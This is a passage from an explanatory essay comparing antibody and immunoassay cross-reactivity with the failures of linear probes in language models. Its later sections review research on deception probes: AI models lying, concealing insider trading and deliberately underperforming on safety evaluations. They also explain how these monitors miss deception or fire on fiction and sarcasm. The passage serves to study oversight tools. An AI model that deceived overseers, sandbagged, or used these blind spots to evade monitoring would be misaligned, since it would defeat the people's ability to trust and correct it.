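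A negative opiate screen therefore doesn't show that a patient has taken no opioids. Siemens Healthineers' *Immunoassays for Drug Monitoring* says that synthetic opioids such as fentanyl and methadone are unlikely to trigger the company's opiate assay at typical urine concentrations, because their structures are so different from those of opiates. Makers have responded by selling separate assays for oxycodone and some other drugs.

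A less selective antibody could also react to unwanted drugs, because these can be just as similar to the target as the wanted ones. An amphetamine screen should ideally detect MDMA (ecstasy), which has a similarity score of 0.361 against amphetamine, but the decongestant pseudoephedrine scores 0.391 and the antidepressant bupropion 0.321.

Makers have settled this conflict very differently. In Krasowski and colleagues' comparison, 1,300 ng/mL of MDMA gave the same result as 1,000 ng/mL of amphetamine on Abbott's assay, a cross-reactivity of 77%. On Roche's assay, it took 697,000 ng/mL, a cross-reactivity of 0.14%. A patient who had taken MDMA could test positive at one hospital and negative at the next, even though both assays were working as their makers described.

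### Cross-reactants found after marketing

A table of cross-reactants can only cover what the maker thought to test. Thermo Fisher lists 36 unrelated compounds that gave a negative result, about half as many as Immunalysis tested. Only Thermo Fisher lists fentanyl, and only Immunalysis lists the antidepressant venlafaxine. Neither lists any quinolones, a widely used family of antibiotics.

Quinolones can cause false positives in some opiate assays. Meatherall and Dai (1997), in *False-positive EMIT-II opiates from ofloxacin*, added four quinolones to drug-free urine. One of them, ofloxacin, produced a positive result at 200,000 ng/mL, a cross-reactivity of 0.16%.

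Cross-reactivity this low can still matter, because antibiotics can reach very high concentrations in urine. Baden, Horowitz and colleagues, in *Quinolones and false-positive urine screening for opiates by immunoassay technology* (2001), tested 13 quinolones on five opiate assays. Nine of the quinolones produced a false positive on at least one assay, and four of the assays gave a false positive for at least one quinolone. They also tested six healthy volunteers who took ofloxacin or the related drug levofloxacin, and all six tested positive.

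A maker could miss such a drug by testing it only in drug-free urine. Suppose a maker had tested ofloxacin on Meatherall and Dai's assay at 100,000 ng/mL, the amount Immunalysis used for most drugs. At 0.16% cross-reactivity, it would have added about 160 ng/mL of apparent morphine. Drug-free urine would have stayed well below the 300 ng/mL cutoff, and the maker would have listed ofloxacin as negative in the insert. Urine that already contained 225 ng/mL of morphine would have read about 385 ng/mL and tested positive.

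Ranking candidates by chemical similarity might not have helped. Levofloxacin's similarity to morphine scores only 0.560, far below oxycodone's and slightly above that of several synthetic opioids that cause little or no reaction. One possible reason is that the score compares whole molecules, while an antibody may touch only part of its target. Krasowski and colleagues cite a crystal structure in which an antibody bound the water-repelling part of morphine and left much of the rest exposed.

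Sena, Kazimi and Wu, in *False-positive phencyclidine immunoassay results caused by venlafaxine and O-desmethylvenlafaxine* (2002), reported that venlafaxine and the product the body makes from it could trigger a test for phencyclidine (PCP), a hallucinogenic street drug. Other researchers found that quetiapine, an antipsychotic, could trigger tests for tricyclic antidepressants. Krasowski and colleagues give venlafaxine, quetiapine and the quinolones as examples of cross-reactants first reported in medical journals rather than in package inserts.

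Quetiapine also shows why testing the drug itself may not be enough. Krasowski and colleagues tested it and three of its metabolites, the compounds the body converts it into, on two tricyclic assays. On one assay, 100,000 ng/mL of quetiapine gave the same result as 1,000 ng/mL of a tricyclic, but 50,000 ng/mL of one metabolite was enough to give that result. A maker that tested only quetiapine would have missed the stronger cross-reactant. None of the four compounds affected the other assay.

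CLSI's *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry* warns that "No practical interference testing strategy can identify all interferents" and gives metabolites as an example of what a screen may miss. A screen can also produce false alarms if the chemical tested differs from the form that occurs in patients. Thermo Fisher likewise warns that substances not listed in its table may cause false results.

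A cross-reactant reported in a paper may still be missing from later package inserts. Thermo Fisher's insert dates from almost two decades after Baden and colleagues' paper, and Immunalysis also ran its tests after that paper came out. Their assays may not respond to quinolones at all, and the list for at least one other opiate assay does include ofloxacin. But a doctor with a patient on levofloxacin can't tell from either company's list whether the drug doesn't affect the assay or was never tested.

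Even a cross-reactant that the maker has listed can cause most of the positive results. Over two years, Krasowski and colleagues' hospitals recorded ten positive PCP screens, and only one of those patients had taken PCP. Eight had apparently high levels of the cough medicine dextromethorphan, and one had a high level of the antihistamine diphenhydramine. The main assay's maker had already reported that 12,000 ng/mL of dextromethorphan gives the same reading as 25 ng/mL of PCP, a cross-reactivity of only 0.2%. But cough medicine overdoses were much more common than PCP use.

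### Testing antibodies on cells without the target

Biologists can look for cross-reactions without first listing the molecules that might cause them. To check an antibody meant to find a particular protein in cells, they test it on normal cells and on knockout cells, which are cells of the same type whose gene for that protein has been disabled. If the signal vanishes in the knockout cells, the target protein was its source. If some of it remains, the antibody is binding something else, or the method itself produces some background signal.

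Ayoubi and colleagues (2023) tested 614 commercial antibodies against 65 human proteins in *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*. More than half failed in at least one of three common laboratory uses. Makers had recommended 578 of the antibodies for western blots, which separate a cell's proteins by size before the antibody is added. Of these, 44% worked, 35% detected the target but also bound other proteins, and 21% failed to detect the target. Makers had recommended 293 for immunofluorescence, which makes the target glow inside the cell, and only 39% of those worked.

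Makers can sell these research antibodies without the kind of evidence that Immunalysis had to submit, so the failure rates don't apply to hospital assays. But the rates show how unreliable a maker's own recommendation can be when nobody checks it. The results conflicted with makers' recommendations for 409 antibodies. Of these, the companies then withdrew 73 from sale and changed their advice on another 153.

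Ayoubi, MacDougall and colleagues (2026), in *A validated antibody toolbox for ALS research*, tested 303 antibodies against 33 proteins linked to the nerve disease ALS, and 80% detected their target in western blots. An antibody could meet this criterion if the target's band disappeared in knockout cells, even if it also bound other proteins. The comparable figure from 2023, which also includes antibodies that bound other proteins, is 79%, so this is little evidence of improvement. In immunofluorescence, 46% passed.

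A knockout is a strong control because it removes the target and leaves nearly everything else in place. A panel tests the antibody only against chosen substances at chosen concentrations, whereas a knockout cell contains thousands of other proteins at their natural levels, including any cross-reactants nobody thought to test.

Biddle, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples at risk*, compare the knockout with two weaker alternatives, knockdown and overexpression. A knockdown only reduces the amount of target, so any remaining signal could come from the leftover target or a cross-reactant. Overexpression makes the cell produce extra target, which shows that the antibody can detect the protein when it is plentiful but doesn't show whether it also binds to anything else.

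The 2023 results support this ranking of controls. Ayoubi and colleagues could confirm only 38% of the immunofluorescence recommendations that makers had based on indirect evidence, such as whether the signal matched what was already known about the protein. They confirmed 16 of the 20 (80%) that makers had based on tests in knockout or knockdown cells.

Knockout tests have limits too. A cell line makes only some of the body's proteins, so an antibody that passes in one cell type could still bind an unintended protein in another tissue. The test also doesn't identify what else the antibody binds. Some proteins can't be knocked out because cells die without them, so Ayoubi, MacDougall and colleagues had to use a knockdown for one such protein, VCP.

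Whether an antibody passes a knockout test also depends on the threshold researchers choose. In the 2026 study, an antibody passed in immunofluorescence if normal cells were at least 1.5 times as bright as knockout cells. It could therefore pass even if cells without the target were two-thirds as bright as normal cells, although some of that brightness would be background glow.

If no antibody for a protein gives a signal that disappears in knockout cells, the experiment may be at fault. *A guide to selecting high-performing renewable antibodies for KIF5A (Q12840)* explains that at least one specific antibody must work before researchers can be confident that normal cells make the protein and knockout cells don't. For five of the ALS proteins, no antibody worked in immunofluorescence, and the researchers could not tell whether the antibodies or the conditions were to blame.

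Makers don't test every antibody this way, mainly because of the cost. Ayoubi and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a knockout validation costs about $25,000, while most antibody products earn less than $5,000 in total sales. Few customers validate the antibodies themselves. Biddle and colleagues found no validation evidence in 84% of 760 papers that used antibodies that had failed every test in the 2023 study.

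YCharOS, the open-science organisation behind the knockout tests, publishes its data for free but does not validate or rate antibodies, so researchers must judge whether one suits their experiment. Another initiative, Only Good Antibodies, turns such data into recommendations. Its database covers 1,617 antibodies against the products of 155 genes, with a separate recommendation for each laboratory use because an antibody that works in a western blot may fail in immunofluorescence.

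## Why does a probe for one concept respond to another?

Prednisolone cross-reacts in a cortisol assay because the two molecules share most of their surface. Similarly, if the linear representation hypothesis is right, concepts are represented as directions, and a probe for one concept can respond to another whose direction is close. A probe can also learn a related concept from its training examples, as the scam-email probe did with sales language. A small model of both causes shows how large an error each can produce.

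### A model with two concepts

Let T be 1 if a text contains the target concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 or 0 in the same way for one related concept. Suppose that the activations for the text are

h = T·u + N·v + noise

where u and v are directions of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is c = u·v, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, organise their survey around the same kind of sum, with many concepts instead of two.

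The probe's score is w·h + b. Adding the target to a text raises the score by w·u, and adding only the related concept raises it by w·v, so

cross-reactivity = (w·v) / (w·u).

In the scam example, fraud and sales language had one coordinate each, with weights of 2 and 1, so the cross-reactivity was 50%. Cross-reactivity can also be negative, in which case the related concept lowers the score and can hide the target, as boric acid did in the opiate assay.

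### Overlapping directions

Suppose the builder finds the target's direction exactly and sets w = u. Then

cross-reactivity = (u·v) / (u·u) = c.

If c is 0.65, the related concept raises the score by 65% as much as the target does. Better examples of the target won't reduce this effect, because the probe's direction already exactly matches the direction the model uses to represent the target.

The direction in which a model represents a concept may not be the best one for a probe, though. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this direction can differ from the one that reads the concept out, and that the two can even be almost at right angles. With c = 0.65, a probe of length 1 at right angles to v would not respond to the related concept at all, but the target would move its score by only 0.76 instead of 1.

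### Correlated training examples

Builders don't know u and have to estimate it from examples. Suppose half of the training texts contain the target, and T and N agree (both present or both absent) in a share ρ of the texts. The texts with the target average u + ρv, and those without it average (1 − ρ)v. A builder who subtracts one average from the other gets

w = u + (2ρ − 1)v

and therefore

cross-reactivity = (c + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c).

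If the directions are at right angles (c = 0) and the concepts agree in 90% of the examples (ρ = 0.9), cross-reactivity is 80%, all of it due to the builder's choice of texts. If c is 0.65 at the same level of agreement, cross-reactivity rises to about 95%, and the probe can hardly distinguish the two concepts. When the examples are balanced (ρ = 0.5), the overlap c is the only source of cross-reactivity.

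These figures assume that both concepts move the activations equally far. If the related concept moves them twice as far, the 80% becomes 320%. A probe could therefore respond more strongly to a related concept than to its target, like the microcystin assay that responded more strongly to a different toxin.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. Suppose again that c = 0 and ρ = 0.9, with the threshold halfway between the two group averages and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. On new texts with the same mix of concepts, the probe classifies about 95% correctly. But it flags about 40% of the texts that contain only the related concept. These texts are only a tenth of the negatives, so they have little effect on overall accuracy. If they made up half of the negatives when the probe was used, the false positive rate would be about 20% instead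 of 5%.

### Letting an optimiser choose the weights

An optimiser can do better than subtracting averages, because it can exploit the texts in which only one of the two concepts is present. Those texts show that N varies even when T doesn't, so any weight on v adds scatter to the scores within each group. For a linear probe fitted by least squares to unlimited examples, with c = 0 and noise of standard deviation σ in every direction,

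cross-reactivity = (2ρ − 1)·σ² / (σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)).

The term ρ(1 − ρ) is the variance of N within each group. The fitted probe puts little weight on v when the noise is small compared with that variance, and more when the noise is large, because v then adds useful information. The following table includes cases with overlap, for which the formula is longer.

| Overlap (c) | Agreement (ρ) | Difference of averages | Fitted, σ = 0.1 | Fitted, σ = 0.3 | Fitted, σ = 1 |
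|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 65% | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 80% | 8% | 40% | 73% |
| 0.65 | 0.9 | 95% | 22% | 69% | 92% |

A probe's cross-reactivity can be 8% or 80% on the same model and the same texts, depending on how the builder computes the probe's weights. Sotnikov and colleagues similarly found that the cross-reactivity of antibodies changed with the assay format.

The fitted figures are optimistic because they assume unlimited examples. A builder with 100 texts and ρ = 0.9 has thousands of weights to set and only about ten texts in which the concepts disagree. If ρ is 1, the concepts never disagree, and cross-reactivity is 100% at any noise level.

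### Does crowding explain the overlap?

One possible source of c is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Many researchers think language models do this. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap.

The Welch bound gives the minimum. For M directions in d dimensions, with M larger than d, at least one pair must have a cosine whose square is no smaller than

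(M − d) / (d(M − 1)).

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a short proof. The cosines of all pairs form an M-by-M table. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to M. The table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which also add up to M. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their squares add up to at least M²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the M ones on the diagonal and dividing by the M(M − 1) other entries gives the bound for the average squared cosine, and the largest squared cosine can't be below the average.

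For 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is a cosine of about 0.015, which is a cross-reactivity of 1.5% if w = u. Adding far more concepts barely raises the bound. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) lists stricter versions for very crowded spaces, and the strictest gives only 0.018 even with 100 million concepts.

Directions in real models may overlap more than this minimum, but even random directions wouldn't exceed it by much. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) predicts typical overlaps of around 1/√d under heavy crowding, which is 0.016 here. If all 100,000 directions were random, a typical concept's closest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.07 with it. A cosine of 0.65 must therefore have some cause other than crowding.

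Crowding adds noise to a probe's score. If a text contains 100 other concepts, each with a random overlap of about 0.016, their combined effect on the score is typically about 0.16. As the table shows, more noise makes it harder for an optimiser to separate the target from a related concept. The problem is severe in very small spaces. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts that share a single dimension, where any linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. A model with thousands of activations is far from that case.

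Petrella's odds for antibodies applied only to random epitopes. The Welch bound is similarly limited because it doesn't show which concepts overlap. A model could keep nearly all pairs of concepts apart and still represent two related ones with almost the same direction.

### Why related concepts lie close together

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect a probe for one concept to respond to another. The researchers trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Each list had to be compressed into far fewer numbers, in some runs only 200. Because the concepts were words, the researchers knew which word each direction stood for.

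To reconstruct a word, the network adds up contributions from every word in the passage, each in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the direction of the word being reconstructed. Overlap between unrelated words adds error, so it is best kept small. But "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so overlap between them improves the reconstruction by raising the estimate for "Christmas" when "December" is present, which is usually right.

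In the trained networks, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names, and the months lay in a circle. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800. They became clear again when Prieto and colleagues penalised large weights, which is standard practice in training language models. The penalty favours overlaps because storing every word separately takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while a solution that uses overlaps takes a total roughly equal to the number of dimensions.

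*Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls a similar effect structural interference. In its example, the features for a hand game interfere with one another, and so do the features for a coin, but the two sets don't interfere with each other.

A probe's direction overlaps most with the directions of the concepts it is most likely to confuse with its target. A probe that reads along the "Christmas" direction will give a raised score to a passage about a December election. The overlap helps with typical text, where the two concepts appear together, but causes errors when one appears without the other, as in hard negatives.

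These networks are tiny, and their concepts are single words. Prieto and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar clusters and circles in large language models, but we can't infer from such patterns the cosine between the directions for, say, deception and fiction.

### Probes for known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how probes for language models behave when two concepts are correlated in the probes' training examples. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences, each with four labels: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment, and domain, such as news or science. The labels let them oversample combinations such as positive sentences about science and train probes on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

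Each probe was accurate on the concept it was trained to detect and close to chance on the others. The probes' quality held steady until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.5, then declined.

In the two-concept model, the correlation between T and N is 2ρ − 1, so a correlation of 0.5 means they agree in 75% of examples. The least-squares formula gives a similar curve. With c = 0 and noise of 0.1, cross-reactivity is 3% at a correlation of 0.5, 16% at 0.9, and 100% at 1. So a moderate correlation in the training data may do little harm if the builder has enough examples and fits the weights. But Mueller and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of sentences, and concepts like tense and domain are largely unrelated. Their result is good evidence about correlated examples but weak evidence about concepts whose directions overlap.

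The researchers also looked at sparse autoencoders, networks that translate activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Most features tracked only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over several features. The researchers then steered the models by turning up the feature most closely tied to one concept, and used other probes to see what changed in the final layer.

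Steering usually changed the intended concept, but it changed others too. On average, the effect on the intended concept was between 25% and 84% as large as the effects on all the other concepts combined, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. That total covers several concepts, so any one side effect could still be small. A feature can therefore detect one concept specifically and still change others when it is steered, which matters when testing a probe by changing one concept inside the model.

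The two-concept model assumes that concepts add up in the activations. A finding by Mueller and colleagues supports this, although they measured final-layer scores rather than activations. When they steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects.

### Accurate image probes that depend on the background

The clearest evidence that probes rely on related concepts comes from work on images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on the activations of the image classifier ResNet50. For each probe, they used 50 images with the object and 50 without it.

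They first tried to train probes without images of their target. For "horse", they collected images without horses that the ordinary probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without horses. They then tested both probes on horse images. Across all 148 objects, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the second set 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two probes for an object was 0.62.

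In the two-concept model, the ordinary probe's false positives contain only the related concept, so the second probe points along v. With c = 0 and ρ = 0.9, its cosine with u + 0.8v would be 0.62 as well. That match is limited evidence, because the ordinary probe selected the second probe's examples, and the second could therefore resemble the first even where the first was right. For example, a van mistaken for a car has real car features, which the second probe could learn.

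Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' other main experiment doesn't have this weakness. They kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, not much better than guessing. They also mapped which parts of an image raised the score. The probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation. The probe for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there is a sign that the photo was taken outdoors.

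Objects on random backgrounds look odd, and ResNet50 may represent them badly. If so, part of the drop comes from ResNet50 rather than the probe. Even probes trained on outlines of the objects reached at most 61% on these images.

Fitted probes became more accurate as the number of training examples grew, but probes made by subtracting averages didn't. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that if 99 out of 100 horse images show a pasture, one horse on a beach hardly changes the average, but an optimiser can adjust a fitted probe's weights to classify that image correctly. The two-concept model also predicts this difference.

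The reported cosine between the probes for "sink" and "toilet" is 0.44. Either the overlap c or correlated examples could produce this value. If both probes are made by subtracting averages over the same examples, and the true directions are at right angles, the cosine between the probes is 2k / (1 + k²), where k = 2ρ − 1 and ρ is the fraction of examples in which the two labels agree. For ρ = 0.9 the cosine is 0.98, and a cosine of 0.44 requires agreement in only 62% of examples. Sinks and toilets often appear in the same bathroom photographs, so the reported cosine may reflect the choice of photographs more than how ResNet50 represents the two objects.

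### Do single neurons mix concepts?

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that language models are much more orderly internally than the theory of superposition suggests. They studied neurons, units inside each processing block that each add a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. If a neuron fires for several unrelated concepts, a probe that relies mainly on that neuron will confuse them.

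Such neurons seem to be rare. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative firing separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. These findings agree with the estimate from the Welch bound that lack of room needn't cause large errors between unrelated concepts.

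Neither finding rules out confusion between related concepts, and some of Cammarata's examples suggest it is common. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. In a smaller network, one neuron may respond to many kinds of car that a larger network would divide among several neurons. Cammarata counts such a neuron as clean because everything it responds to belongs together. But a probe for one kind of car that relied on this neuron would cross-react with the others.

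The directions for two concepts can overlap even when each neuron responds to a single, easily described category. For example, suppose three neurons add vectors at right angles to each other. One fires only for lies, one for any false statement, and one only for honest mistakes. A lie activates the first two and an honest mistake the last two, so if the neurons contribute equally, the directions are (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 1)/√2. The cosine between these is 0.5, so a probe along the direction for lies has a cross-reactivity of 50% with honest mistakes.

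A probe can be specific even when the neurons it reads are mixed, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. Shi and colleagues note that concept directions at right angles to each other can still produce mixed neurons if they don't line up with individual neurons. With two neurons, for example, the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 each involve both neurons, yet a linear probe can separate the two concepts perfectly. So we can't infer a probe's specificity from whether each neuron responds to only one concept.

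Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, acknowledge that the label can depend on what counts as a single concept. They wrote a short description of what each neuron responds to and asked an AI judge to predict from it whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which rarely contains a closely related concept. Such easy negatives raise the score, as they do with AUROC.

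Using a single neuron as the detector doesn't avoid the need for probes either. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A model's predictions also depend on many neurons at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the number of neurons that must stay active per token to keep predictions almost unchanged rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

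The same group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure by labelling neurons. That test would presumably count a neuron that fires for any false statement as having a single function, so even a result of 100% would not show how much the directions for lies and honest mistakes overlap.

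## What do deception probes respond to besides deception?

Besides being deceptive, a lie is normally false, is often a less likely model output than the truth, and often breaks the model's instructions. A probe trained on examples of lying could learn any of these related concepts. Several research groups have looked for such errors, so deception probes are a good test of the two-concept model's predictions.

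Some of these probes target lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, while others target deception more broadly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

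The earliest deception probes were truth probes, trained to separate true statements from false ones. If the model makes a statement that the probe classifies as false, the model may be lying.

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained such probes on LLaMA-30B, using small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. Their statements covered topics such as animals, cities, companies and scientific facts. The probes were generally accurate even on a topic they hadn't seen in training. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes they tested on negated statements did worse than chance.

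A probe that scores below chance is making a systematic error. A probe that responded to whether "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together, and ignored the "not", would get every negated statement wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann didn't establish that this was the cause. But when they retrained the probes on the original versions of the test statements, along with negated statements from another topic, the probes still did poorly.

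Builders now include negated statements in the training data, but Levinstein and Herrmann's other argument is harder to answer. Builders can train a truth probe only on statements whose truth they know, and nearly all of these are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say in public. A probe that detected any of those properties would do well on the usual tests. In the two-concept model, this means ρ is close to 1, so cross-reactivity approaches 100% however the builder computes the weights. More examples can remove some of these correlations, but builders can't label statements as true when nobody knows whether they are.

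### A lie probe that fired on fiction and code

In 2024, a researcher tested a lie probe in Mistral-7B, a small open model, on five kinds of request, some of them unrelated to lying. The probe followed a method from Zou and colleagues. The model stated facts and lies in matched pairs, and the probe used the direction along which the activations in each pair differed most. The probe then scored the honesty of each token the model wrote from 0 to 1.

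| Requests | Comparison | What looked dishonest to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a lie about a topic | Tell a fact about it | The lies |
| Questions with no answer, such as the ingredients of an invented potion | Similar questions with an answer | The invented answers |
| Write a story | Write a factual account | The stories |
| Write code or solve a reasoning problem | None | Many correct answers |
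| Give a preference or opinion | Objective questions | Few opinions, but statements of having no preference, and correct answers of "no" |

The probe was very sensitive. About three-quarters of the time, tokens in lies scored below 0.1 and tokens in facts scored above 0.8. But small changes to an innocent request could also trigger it. It responded much more strongly to a program that printed "do as i say" ten times than to one that printed "hello world" ten times. It also responded more strongly to a subtraction problem about "qubiots", an invented word, than to the same problem about dollars. When the researcher supplied the answer to "Do you like dogs?", only "No" triggered the probe.

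The probe may have detected whether the model was doing anything other than recalling a familiar fact. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) cites the experiment as evidence for this. Honesty and recall always went together in the training pairs, so training did not require the probe to separate them.

The researcher then tried to repair the probe by pairing each lie once with a fact and once with the opening of a story, labelling both the fact and the story as honest. Subtracting averages and the original method both failed on this mixture, presumably because the many obvious differences between stories and lies obscured the other differences. Logistic regression, which fits the weights with an optimiser, produced a probe that still separated lies from facts but no longer scored stories as dishonest. Its scores for invented answers fell somewhere in between.

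The repaired probe still responded to code, including the "do as i say" program, and to reasoning. Training it on one related concept had removed its response to that concept but not to the others.

The errors also depended on the model. With Phi-3, another small model, the original recipe produced a probe that barely responded to fiction, code or reasoning but also didn't detect invented answers. With Wizard-Vicuna-7B, the probe responded to code and reasoning and didn't detect invented answers either. Anyone who uses a recipe on a new model therefore has to repeat the tests, as Roche had to when it changed the antibody in its cortisol assay.

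### A low false positive rate on ordinary chat

Much of the later work examines a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. To train the probe, they told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then made it begin the same factual statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the". They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the activations came from before the model had produced a true or false ending. The two groups therefore differed only in the instruction. The probe's score for a response is the average of its scores for the tokens.

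According to Natarajan and colleagues, this probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported how many deceptive responses the probe caught at a 1% false positive rate. They set the threshold using answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests that have little to do with deception.

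Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the published code didn't set this threshold the way the method described. The method called for averaging the token scores within each response and choosing a threshold that 1% of responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With this corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught on one test set, Roleplaying, fell from 96% to 73.2%, while the AUROC stayed the same.

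Even with the right threshold, the 1% false positive rate applies only to material like Alpaca. If 5% of a model's honest responses were sarcasm or acting, and the probe flagged 90% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate would be about 5.5%. More than four-fifths of the false positives would come from the sarcasm and acting.

The 90% is realistic. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this probe and a second one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on role-play. They used responses that resembled deception but weren't meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses in four groups, which included sarcasm, a game called "Wrong Answers Only", and an actor rehearsing a line. The rehearsal result is especially informative because the lines were deceptive responses from the original role-play test, which the model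 was now reciting at the user's request.

The probes did better when the model translated or paraphrased those deceptive responses, with false positive rates below 36%. So a false sentence in the output doesn't always trigger them. But in the examples Gupta and colleagues print, the model surrounds its translation or paraphrase with honest comments, which could lower a score averaged over all the tokens.

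The result for responses in the voice of an alien was also below 36%, but in the printed example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so this test may have contained fewer falsehoods. When the speaker was a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the responses and the other probe flagged 4%. The difference presumably comes from their training examples, since both were applied to the same model.

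Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can detect deception-related topics rather than deception itself. Gupta and colleagues' results support this but cover only two probes on one model.

### Matching the probe to the type of deception

Natarajan and colleagues used the standard recipe to train a deception probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. Its mean AUROC was only 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a set in which the model tried to convince a user of something, but 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to lie about well-known facts. On that second set, the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

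Across 2,000 variants of the recipe, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The model layer and the choice of facts and tokens each explained less than 3%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

This suggested training separate probes for separate kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 kinds, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery, from a published classification and wrote a pair of instructions for each. They also wrote 34 general pairs that expressed honesty and dishonesty in different words. The best single probe, which they chose on a small validation set, had a mean AUROC of 0.721 on the ten test sets. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each set raised the mean to 0.797.

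| Test set | Standard probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing how it did on the test. Some of these sets have only about 200 responses, so the top score among 16 probes will be partly luck. To gauge how much, they repeatedly chose the best probe on half of a set and checked whether it was also the best on the other half. It was 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

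They also generated new responses for each of the 16 kinds of deception, a fairer test because the right probe is known in advance. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 kinds. But it was among the three best probes for only eight, so a probe's name is a poor guide to what it detects best.

An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests why the standard probe could do worse than chance. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest. The researchers suggest the standard probe may respond to a speaker telling the truth when the role calls for a lie.

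The weak performance may be partly due to the model, Gemma 2 9B, which is small and dates from 2024. When Cooney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on 31 models, it generally worked better on more capable ones. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly) was 0.77 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.95 for the newer Gemma 4 31B. But the honest responses in that test were answers to trivia questions, so the improvement doesn't show that probes on newer models can distinguish deception from sarcasm or fiction.

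### Deception without a false statement

A probe can also miss deception because its training examples covered only part of the concept. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates this with the court case Bronston v. United States. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

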